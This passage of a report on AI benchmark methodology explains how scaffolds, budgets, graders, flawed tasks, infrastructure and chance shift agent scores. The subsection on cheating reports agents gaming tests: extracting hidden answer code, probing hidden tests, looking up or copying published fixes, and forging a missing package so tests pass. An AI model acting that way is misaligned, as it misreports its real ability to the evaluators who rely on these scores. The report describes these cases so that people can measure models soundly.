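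The SWE-bench Pro figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor. The six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other with SEAL, a standardised scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, about twice that range, from switching to Claude Code. If Claude Code had access to the web in those runs, part of the gain could have come from finding published fixes.

The SWE-bench Verified Mini results come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models through shared scaffolds on nine benchmarks. SWE-agent was built for software repair, while HAL Generalist is a general-purpose scaffold. The 34-point gaps show how much a specialised scaffold can affect scores, but they are a poor estimate of the difference between two good programming scaffolds.

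Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold makes a smaller difference on the full SWE-bench Verified, up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It still considers the scaffold the single biggest influence on results in agent tests.

Starace's experiment is the best evidence for a large effect outside programming. It used GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that can require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The simplest scaffold was a ReAct loop. The second was the planner-then-executor design described above. The third, Planner-Actor-Rater, had separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing progress.

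The 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 excludes runs that failed because of a fault in the software connecting the scaffold to Anthropic's service. The fault mostly affected the two scaffolds with planners. If the failed runs count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points. The true effect is probably between these figures, because counting the failed runs as wrong lowers the planners' scores for a fault they didn't cause, while excluding those runs may leave out some of the harder questions.

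The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser instead of a search tool and lacked a text editor, so the gap reflects the tools as well as the planning. The two scaffolds with planners had identical tools, and Claude Opus 4.7 improved by about the same amount with either. The division into actor and reviewer seems to have mattered little for this model.

On CORE-Bench, Anthropic reported only the combined effect of the changes that raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%, but the HAL researchers reported the steps separately. Switching from a scaffold called CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the score from about 42% to about 78%, and correcting grading errors then raised it to 95%. The scaffold change alone added about 36 points, slightly more than the largest gap in the table.

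### Comparisons with small gaps

Vats and Golev tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line problems. They kept the instructions nearly identical and gave every run 15 minutes. Depending on the scaffold, Qwen solved 48% to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax solved 38% to 46%, so changing the scaffold moved a model's score by at most 8 points.

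However, the study used only 50 tasks, so each is worth 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points, so the study can't rule out a large effect. Its breakdown of failures also implies slightly lower success rates than its main results, and a gap of up to 10 points between scaffolds. The difference may also vary by type of task. OpenHands-SDK solved 69% of the tasks that required writing a new program and the other two solved 38%, but there were only eight such tasks.

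Token use differed far more than accuracy. With Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. The two scaffolds took similar numbers of steps, so the difference came from the tokens counted at each step. Goose's figure works out to only about 750 tokens per step, which seems too few for a scaffold that resends its instructions and history. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds count tokens differently, so the true difference could be well below 40-fold.

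Dan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that scaffold effects can be small. They ran three open models with three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

The bare command line was never the worst choice by a significant margin. As Vats and Golev also found, the scaffold sometimes affected cost more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with each of the three scaffolds.

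Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a gap. Kimi K3's two scores are only 1.7 points apart, but it failed about 26 tasks with Pi and 15 with OpenCode. Dan and colleagues also report results on 51 especially hard tasks. Inkling solved 21 of these with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, a gap of 22 points. Kimi K3's gap was 8 points and GLM-5.3's only 2. Easy tasks therefore don't fully explain the small effect on GLM-5.3, but they may explain the small effect on Inkling.

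Starace also cites a study that ran 62,808 evaluations of scaffolds on safety benchmarks. The study found that scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety when the answer format stayed the same. Some apparent scaffold effects may therefore come from formatting, which is already known to affect scores on multiple-choice tests.

### A rerun that moved the score as much as a new scaffold

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues measured how much chance contributes. They tested three models with the four tau-bench scaffolds on the same 15 shopping tasks, with one attempt at each:

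| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score fell by 0.267, a difference of only four tasks, when the scaffold changed from tool-calling to ReAct. The researchers then repeated the tool-calling test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, and its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. That increase is larger than most of the differences between neighbouring rows in the table.

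The difference between the best and worst scaffold was not statistically significant for any model. But ReAct came last for all three models, so it may really be worse on these tasks. The exact size of any gap and the apparent ranking of the models mean little. For example, Sonnet and GPT-4o tied with the act scaffold, but two more solved tasks would have put either one clearly ahead.

The few-shot scaffold includes worked examples in its instructions, and the HAL researchers found that its examples for airline tasks overlapped with the test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used shopping tasks, so the overlap may not affect their few-shot scores, but it shows how a scaffold can raise a score by leaking answers.

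### Why the results disagree

Some studies change the scaffold more than others. Moving GPT-5 from HAL Generalist to SWE-agent replaces a general-purpose scaffold with a specialised one, while Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK are all mature programming tools. A bigger change should usually have a bigger effect. The effect also depends on the type of task. A command line already gives a model nearly everything it needs for programming, but on a website the scaffold determines how the page is presented and which clicks the model can make. In Guo and colleagues' survey, GPT-4o's scores on WebArena, a test of website tasks, ranged from 19.2% to 54.6% depending on the scaffold.

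Small samples can make equally good scaffolds appear to differ, and the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow as more scaffolds are tested. If chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points, two equally good scaffolds will differ by about 4.5 points on average, and the best and worst of ten by about 12. Guo and colleagues report that 14 of 20 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had gaps of at least 10 points between scaffolds. Submissions run every task five times, so chance can't explain gaps as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But people choose what to submit, and some tune their scaffolds to the test, so these gaps are probably larger than a user would see from switching between ordinary tools.

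Selective reporting has a similar effect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks, and support this with a table of examples in which a new scaffold raised the score. Several of these examples come from companies or researchers who built the scaffold themselves. People who try a new scaffold and see no improvement rarely publish the result. The examples are therefore good evidence that large gains are possible, but not of how large a typical gain is.

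Whether the scaffold or the model matters more also depends on which ones a study includes. Dan and colleagues found that the model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the scaffold 0.3%. On tau-bench, the scaffold explained more than the model, 2.9% against 0.8%. Adding a much weaker model to the tau-bench test would have raised the model's share, and adding a broken scaffold would have raised the scaffold's. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, which makes the scaffold much more likely to matter more than the model. In Dan and colleagues' study, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation, far more than either the model or the scaffold.

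Companies may also train a model to work well with their own scaffold. This could help explain why, on SWE-bench Verified, the scores that companies report with their own scaffolds are 2 to 4 points higher than the best open-source results for the same generation of Claude and Gemini models. But Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to better prompts, selection among several answers and more compute, so it needn't come from training.

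On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 did best with OpenAI's Codex CLI, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst with Google's Gemini CLI, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worst with Anthropic's Claude Code. Training a model with its developer's scaffold may give that pairing an advantage, but developers of other scaffolds can evidently overcome it on a test they have prepared for.

### Do better models depend less on the scaffold?

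A strong model should need less help from its scaffold, since it can plan its own work, notice failed edits and recover from errors. Epoch AI says scaffolds matter especially for weaker models, and Inkling's results support this, as does mini-SWE-agent's success with recent models. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while OpenHands, a much more elaborate scaffold, scored 77.6%.

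Guo and colleagues' survey seems to show the gap shrinking over time. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between open-source scaffolds was 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5". But these figures mix model versions. The last one combines a SWE-agent result for Opus 4 with mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands results for Opus 4.5. The survey's notes make it possible to separate them:

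| Model | SWE-agent with added tools | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 73.2% | 67.6% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not listed | 76.8% | 77.6% |

The gap between scaffolds is 5.6 points for Opus 4 and 0.8 for Opus 4.5. Even the mini-SWE-agent results aren't fully comparable, because Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning to score 76.8%. With medium reasoning, it scored 74.4%.

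The 20-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same problem. Its lowest score, 33.6%, is dated June 2024, while the survey says other entries used the October 2024 version where the source specified one. The scores from the remaining five scaffolds were within 4.6 points of each other. Better scaffolds and mismatched versions could therefore explain much of the apparent trend, even if models have not become less dependent on their scaffolds.

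Starace tested the question directly and predicted that better models would show smaller gaps. These are the differences between each model's best and worst scaffold, without the runs lost to the software fault:

| Model | Easier questions (level 1) | Harder questions (level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
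| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions, where the gap fell steadily from Anthropic's smallest model to its largest. On the harder ones, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap. A better model may depend less on its scaffold for tasks it has nearly mastered but still depend on it for tasks at the limit of its ability. GPT-5.5 had a small gap on the harder questions, so this isn't true of every model.

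Planning helped the Claude models more consistently than the others. On the harder questions, all three Claude models did clearly better with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct, but the difference for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the software fault affected the Claude models, which makes their results less certain. Starace also turned off extended reasoning for every model to save money. A model that reasons before it acts may do much of the planning itself, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use.

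On the harder questions, agents that had a tool request fail still reached the right answer 57% of the time with Planner-Actor-Rater, 51% with the planner-then-executor scaffold and 38% with ReAct. The planner-then-executor scaffold had no reviewer, so having one may not fully explain Planner-Actor-Rater's lead over ReAct. Starace doesn't claim to know the cause.

### Comparing generations of models

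An unnoticed change of scaffold can make progress look much slower or faster than it was. Guo and colleagues' data for Terminal-Bench 2.0 include two OpenAI models with the same two scaffolds:

| Scaffold | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | 35.2% | 54.0% | 18.8 points |
| Codex CLI | 49.6% | 62.9% | 13.3 points |

GPT-5.2 clearly outperformed GPT-5 when both used the same scaffold, whether Codex CLI or Terminus 2. However, someone who compared GPT-5 in Codex CLI with GPT-5.2 in Terminus 2 would see a gain of only 4.4 points and might conclude that progress had stalled. Comparing GPT-5 in Terminus 2 with GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI shows a gain of 27.7 points.

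The same is true over a longer period on SWE-bench Verified. With mini-SWE-agent, scores rose from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 64.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Reasoning settings may have changed, but the scaffold is only about 100 lines, so most of the improvement must have come from the models. We can't tell from the scores whether pretraining or post-training produced it.

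Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. Rankings may change less than scores when the scaffold changes. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations in which the systems' rankings stayed stable even when their scores became hard to predict. The exception is when scores are close, as on SWE-bench Pro, where adding a search helper called WarpGrep raised scores by just over 2 points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

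Models that share a scaffold can still be treated unequally if evaluators tune it for only some of them. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less tuning for the rest. METR therefore regards its results as reasonable lower bounds on what the models could do.

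## Budgets, graders and test environments

Two evaluators can run the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks and get different scores. One may give the model ten times the budget for each task, give credit for half-finished work, or use a machine with more memory. Mistakes in the tasks and chance also change scores.

### Budgets and repeated attempts

A harness can limit the tokens, time, money or attempts that a model gets for each task. A limit that earlier models rarely reached can hold back later ones. Epoch AI raised the token budget on its hardest mathematics problems tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding it, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. If it had kept the old limit, newer models would have run out of tokens more often, and progress could have seemed to slow.

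The effect of a time limit on scores depends on how the harness grades runs that reach it. Dan and colleagues gave each run 50 minutes on their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro and graded whatever the agent had written by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of its 642 runs, but 65 of those still passed. Counting all 78 as failures would have lowered its score from 94.9% to about 85%.

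Extra attempts can raise a score even more. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, by the formula given earlier for parallel attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a model can also average 30% by always solving 30% of the tasks and never solving the rest, in which case five attempts would leave its score at 30%.

Epoch AI's tests on open mathematics problems fall between these extremes. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs. In the official run, each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none.

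Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

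Astra solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts, two of them every time and three only sometimes, so extra attempts helped with few problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the official run, which solved two. The total of five is not a benchmark score, because the problems didn't all get the same budget or number of attempts.

Even the official score depended on how the harness measured spending. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Astra disproved problem 1 in that run, but the true cost was $405, which was over the limit, so they didn't count it. With a limit of $500, the same run would have scored 3 out of 68. The correction is imperfect because the harness also showed Astra the wrong remaining budget,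 and the model paced its work accordingly.

The 3% is therefore a result for one model at one price, and a poor guide to what AI can do with more resources. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source by 29 October 2026, and that many of these solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

Benchmarks with similar names can also have different budget rules. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a model gets one million tokens per problem, including everything it reads. On FrontierMath: Open Problems, the one-million-token limit covers only output, and each problem gets four runs, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

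### Full and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 office-style computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which presents a scaffold for long tasks, reports two scores on this benchmark. Binary accuracy counts only tasks with a perfect final score. Partial accuracy averages the scores of all tasks, including unfinished ones.

One model's published result on this benchmark is 20.6% and another's is 72.6%, but the first counts only fully completed tasks and the second gives partial credit, so the figures don't show which model is ahead. Suppose each task has ten checks. A model that passes all ten on a fifth of the tasks and none on the rest scores 20% by either measure. A model that passes seven checks on every task scores 70% with partial credit and 0% for full completion. Which of these two hypothetical models is better depends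 on whether someone will finish the work by hand.

OSWorld 2.0 results can also differ in the tools and models used. Most of the official baselines only click and type on the screen, while *LongHorizon-Harness* also lets its agent use a command line. The paper uses the same language model as agent, simulated user and evaluator. Epoch AI warns that the choice of model for the grader or simulated user can have a sizable effect on a score.

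A very strict grader can understate what a model knows. Lean almost never accepts a false proof, but a model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the solution relied on a result that Lean's library lacked. Astra's 3% therefore measures its skill at formalising proofs as well as at finding them.

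### Faulty tasks and false ceilings

If a test marks correct answers wrong, scores level off below 100% however good the models become. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Since 2024, frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU.

SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. Software engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one task is to change a diagram tool, and its tests import a function called get_annotation. An agent that makes the change correctly but gives the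 function another name will fail the tests.

About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which OpenAI called a slowdown. On the other 418 tasks, those scores would be about 90% and 97%, with failures falling from about 44 to 14. Models could have been improving steadily while the flawed tasks limited their scores.

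But this calculation assumes that models never passed a flawed task, and some did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI probed three models for such memories, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Part of the six-point gain may therefore have come from memory.

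OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

The record had already reached 80.3%, although no model could honestly score much above 70% if all of these tasks rejected correct work. Some flaws can raise scores by making tasks easier. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

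Dan and colleagues later repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89. One task tells the agent to use an app's folder name if it can't read the app's title. Agents returned "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No earlier system had solved the task, but all five systems solved it once the instructions included the missing rule.

FrontierMath also had many faulty problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a marketing firm's blog, claims that the correction raised all models' scores but left the rankings mostly unchanged. If so, the old scores understated the models' ability but ranked them mostly correctly. A newer model's higher score on the corrected version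 isn't evidence of progress unless Epoch AI has rerun or regraded the older model.

### Cheating

Agents sometimes pass a task without solving it. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

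METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | What it assumes about those runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | The model couldn't have solved the task honestly | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
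| Discard | The remaining runs are representative | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | The model could have solved the task honestly, or the exploit is itself a relevant skill | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It also suspects that the wording of its prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, which would make the cheating rate partly a result of the harness.

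Blocking the cheating and rerunning the model is more informative. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, the model had looked up the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the project's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Marking every looked-up fix as a failure would have given about 32%, so Opus could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

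Dan and colleagues found much the same. One frontier model copied solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it was counted as solving. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds. In both cases, counting cheating as success overstated the model's ability, but counting it as failure understated it by more. This may not hold for METR's long tasks, where a model may be more likely to cheat because it can't find an honest solution.

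Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, dropped further than Opus, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Closing the leak widened the gap between the two models from about 12 points to 19, so the open network had made Composer look closer to Opus than it was.

Even with the network blocked, some agents that couldn't download a missing software package forged one, and their work passed the tests in the environment where they had forged it. Dan and colleagues caught this by moving only the agents' code changes to a fresh copy of the project and running the tests there.

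### Memory limits and failed requests

An agent that writes and runs programs can fail because its computer is weak or unreliable. Evaluators usually run each task in a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. Anthropic's system killed containers as soon as they exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system let them exceed those resources briefly.

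Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource limits with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks:

| Limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the model use approaches that had been impossible. On one task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages. Under a tight limit, this uses up the memory before they write any code. Other models write the calculation from scratch and need far less memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another, even when both get the same machine.

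The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw scores move in the same direction across several Claude models but didn't rigorously test models from other companies. Its staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, though they haven't measured this.

Failed requests can lower a model's score even when the model makes no mistakes. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems, and under its rules Epoch generally counted these as wrong answers. Grok 4 solved only one problem, or 2%, so it might have scored much higher without the errors.

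Leaving out the affected tasks makes the score on the full benchmark uncertain. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of trouble with its test environments. A model that scores 70% on 477 tasks could score from 67% to 71% on all 500.

### Which gaps are too small to read

Even a perfect harness leaves some uncertainty, because a benchmark is a limited sample of tasks and a model doesn't give the same answers every time. If a model gets one attempt at each of n independent tasks and succeeds on a share p of them, the standard error of its score is approximately

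√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.05 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way. The difference between two such scores from separate reports has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a gap of less than 5 or 6 points could be due to chance.

Evaluators can detect smaller gaps if they have the results for each task. Suppose one model solves 350 of 500 tasks and another solves 365. If their results differ on only 45 tasks, with the second model solving 30 of those and the first solving 15, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.3 points. The 3-point gap is then unlikely to be due to chance, although evaluators could not have determined this from the totals alone.

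Some of the noise in benchmark scores comes from the model's own variability, which repeated runs can measure. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen, and setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variation. On the 15 tau-bench tasks described earlier, rerunning the same setup changed the score by 13 points. Averaging several runs reduces this part of the noise, but reporting the best of several runs inflates the score.

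The formula doesn't account for differences between harnesses. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps below 3 points on agent tests unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. That threshold is a sensible minimum for large benchmarks but far too low for small ones.

The corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 points, or 2.4 on the 41 private problems that Epoch AI normally uses. At a score of 50%, the standard error on 43 problems is 7.6 points. If only overall scores are available, two models near that level would have to differ by about 21 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A gain of one to three problems therefore doesn't show whether a new model is substantially better than the last or no better.

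On FrontierMath Erdős, Astra's score of 2 out of 68 against another model's 0 is also weak evidence on its own. If the two models were equally good and exactly two of their attempts succeeded, both successes would be Astra's about a quarter of the time. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence, because Astra solved the same two problems in all ten of its attempts at them.

As scores approach 100%, the standard error shrinks, but so do the gaps between models. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, a difference of two tasks, which is too small to show which model is better. The gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash at 94.9% and Inkling at 89.9% is large enough to be meaningful, at least for those models with that scaffold and those reasoning settings.

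METR's time horizons become similarly unstable when models solve most of the hardest tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours therefore doesn't show that it was worse than Opus 4.6, or that progress stalled between them.

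## Fixed or tailored harness: GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The gap was large at all six levels of reasoning effort the foundation tested, so chance can't explain it. The harnesses differed mainly in how much of its earlier thinking the model could still use.

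### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The player must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The foundation publishes 25 games as a demonstration and scores models on 55 others, which only the companies being tested receive.

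The score compares the model's actions with those of people who were also new to the game. Ten members of the public tried each one. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished by their number of actions and uses the upper median, such as the third best of five, as the baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the model takes a, the level earns

(h / a)²

up to a limit slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Official runs stop at five times the baseline, where a level would earn only 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think, write notes or run code without lowering its score.

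Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, they count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the game's score. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level, and a model finishes the first three in 20, 40 and 20 actions and then gets stuck. It earns 1/15 for the first level, a quarter of the 2/15 for the second and 3/15 for the third, for a total of 30%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

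A score of 100% therefore means finishing every level of every game with about as few actions as the baseline player. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two testers finished each game. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### What each harness lets the model remember

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models and carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features a company designed for its own models. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

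In July, OpenAI had explained why this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers examined how GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, played in the official harness of the time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold only about 42 grids.

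*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LS20, a public game in which the player carries a symbol that has to match a target, and touching a marker rotates the symbol. Suppose a model touches the marker, sees the symbol turn and works out that two more touches will produce a match. If the harness discards this reasoning, the next request includes the earlier grids and moves but not the conclusion or the plan, so the model has to work them out again before its next move. About 40 moves later, the grid in which the symbol turned is no longer in the request either, and the model may have to rediscover the rule by experiment, which uses up actions. A model that keeps its reasoning can continue with the plan, and compaction can preserve the rule for the rest of the game.

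Good notes make up for some of the loss, and ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise. Astra recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Its Standard score therefore measures its note-taking as well as its skill at the games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
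|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The gap between the harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra gained more than 60 points from the Provider Adapter. If that setting turns off private reasoning completely, there was no reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from the better handling of the conversation. OpenAI's July figures for Sol don't separate the effects of the two features either, because OpenAI gives a score only for both together.

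Astra also scored lower in the Standard harness with low reasoning effort than with none. Perhaps it reasoned more in the visible reply when private reasoning was off, and the harness kept that reply. But each score comes from a single run, so this is a guess.

The 99.9% run cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $342 per game compared with about $475. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Human testers were still far cheaper, at about $13 for each game they attempted plus $5 for each one they completed.

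### How people read the two scores

In its launch post, OpenAI said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. That is true of the Provider Adapter results, but in the Standard harness a better model could still score higher than Astra.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies and now reports both scores with labels. It called Astra a step change in capability but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

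The technology site The Next Web took a harsher view in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It objected to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many people had done after the launch. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. The site admitted that its launch coverage had made the same mistake.

The correction is right, but the title goes too far. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI gave it retained reasoning and compaction, so these features don't bring every model close to 100%. With the Standard harness, Astra beat Sol by 55 points. The better model and the better harness both contributed a great deal.

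### Which harness suits which question

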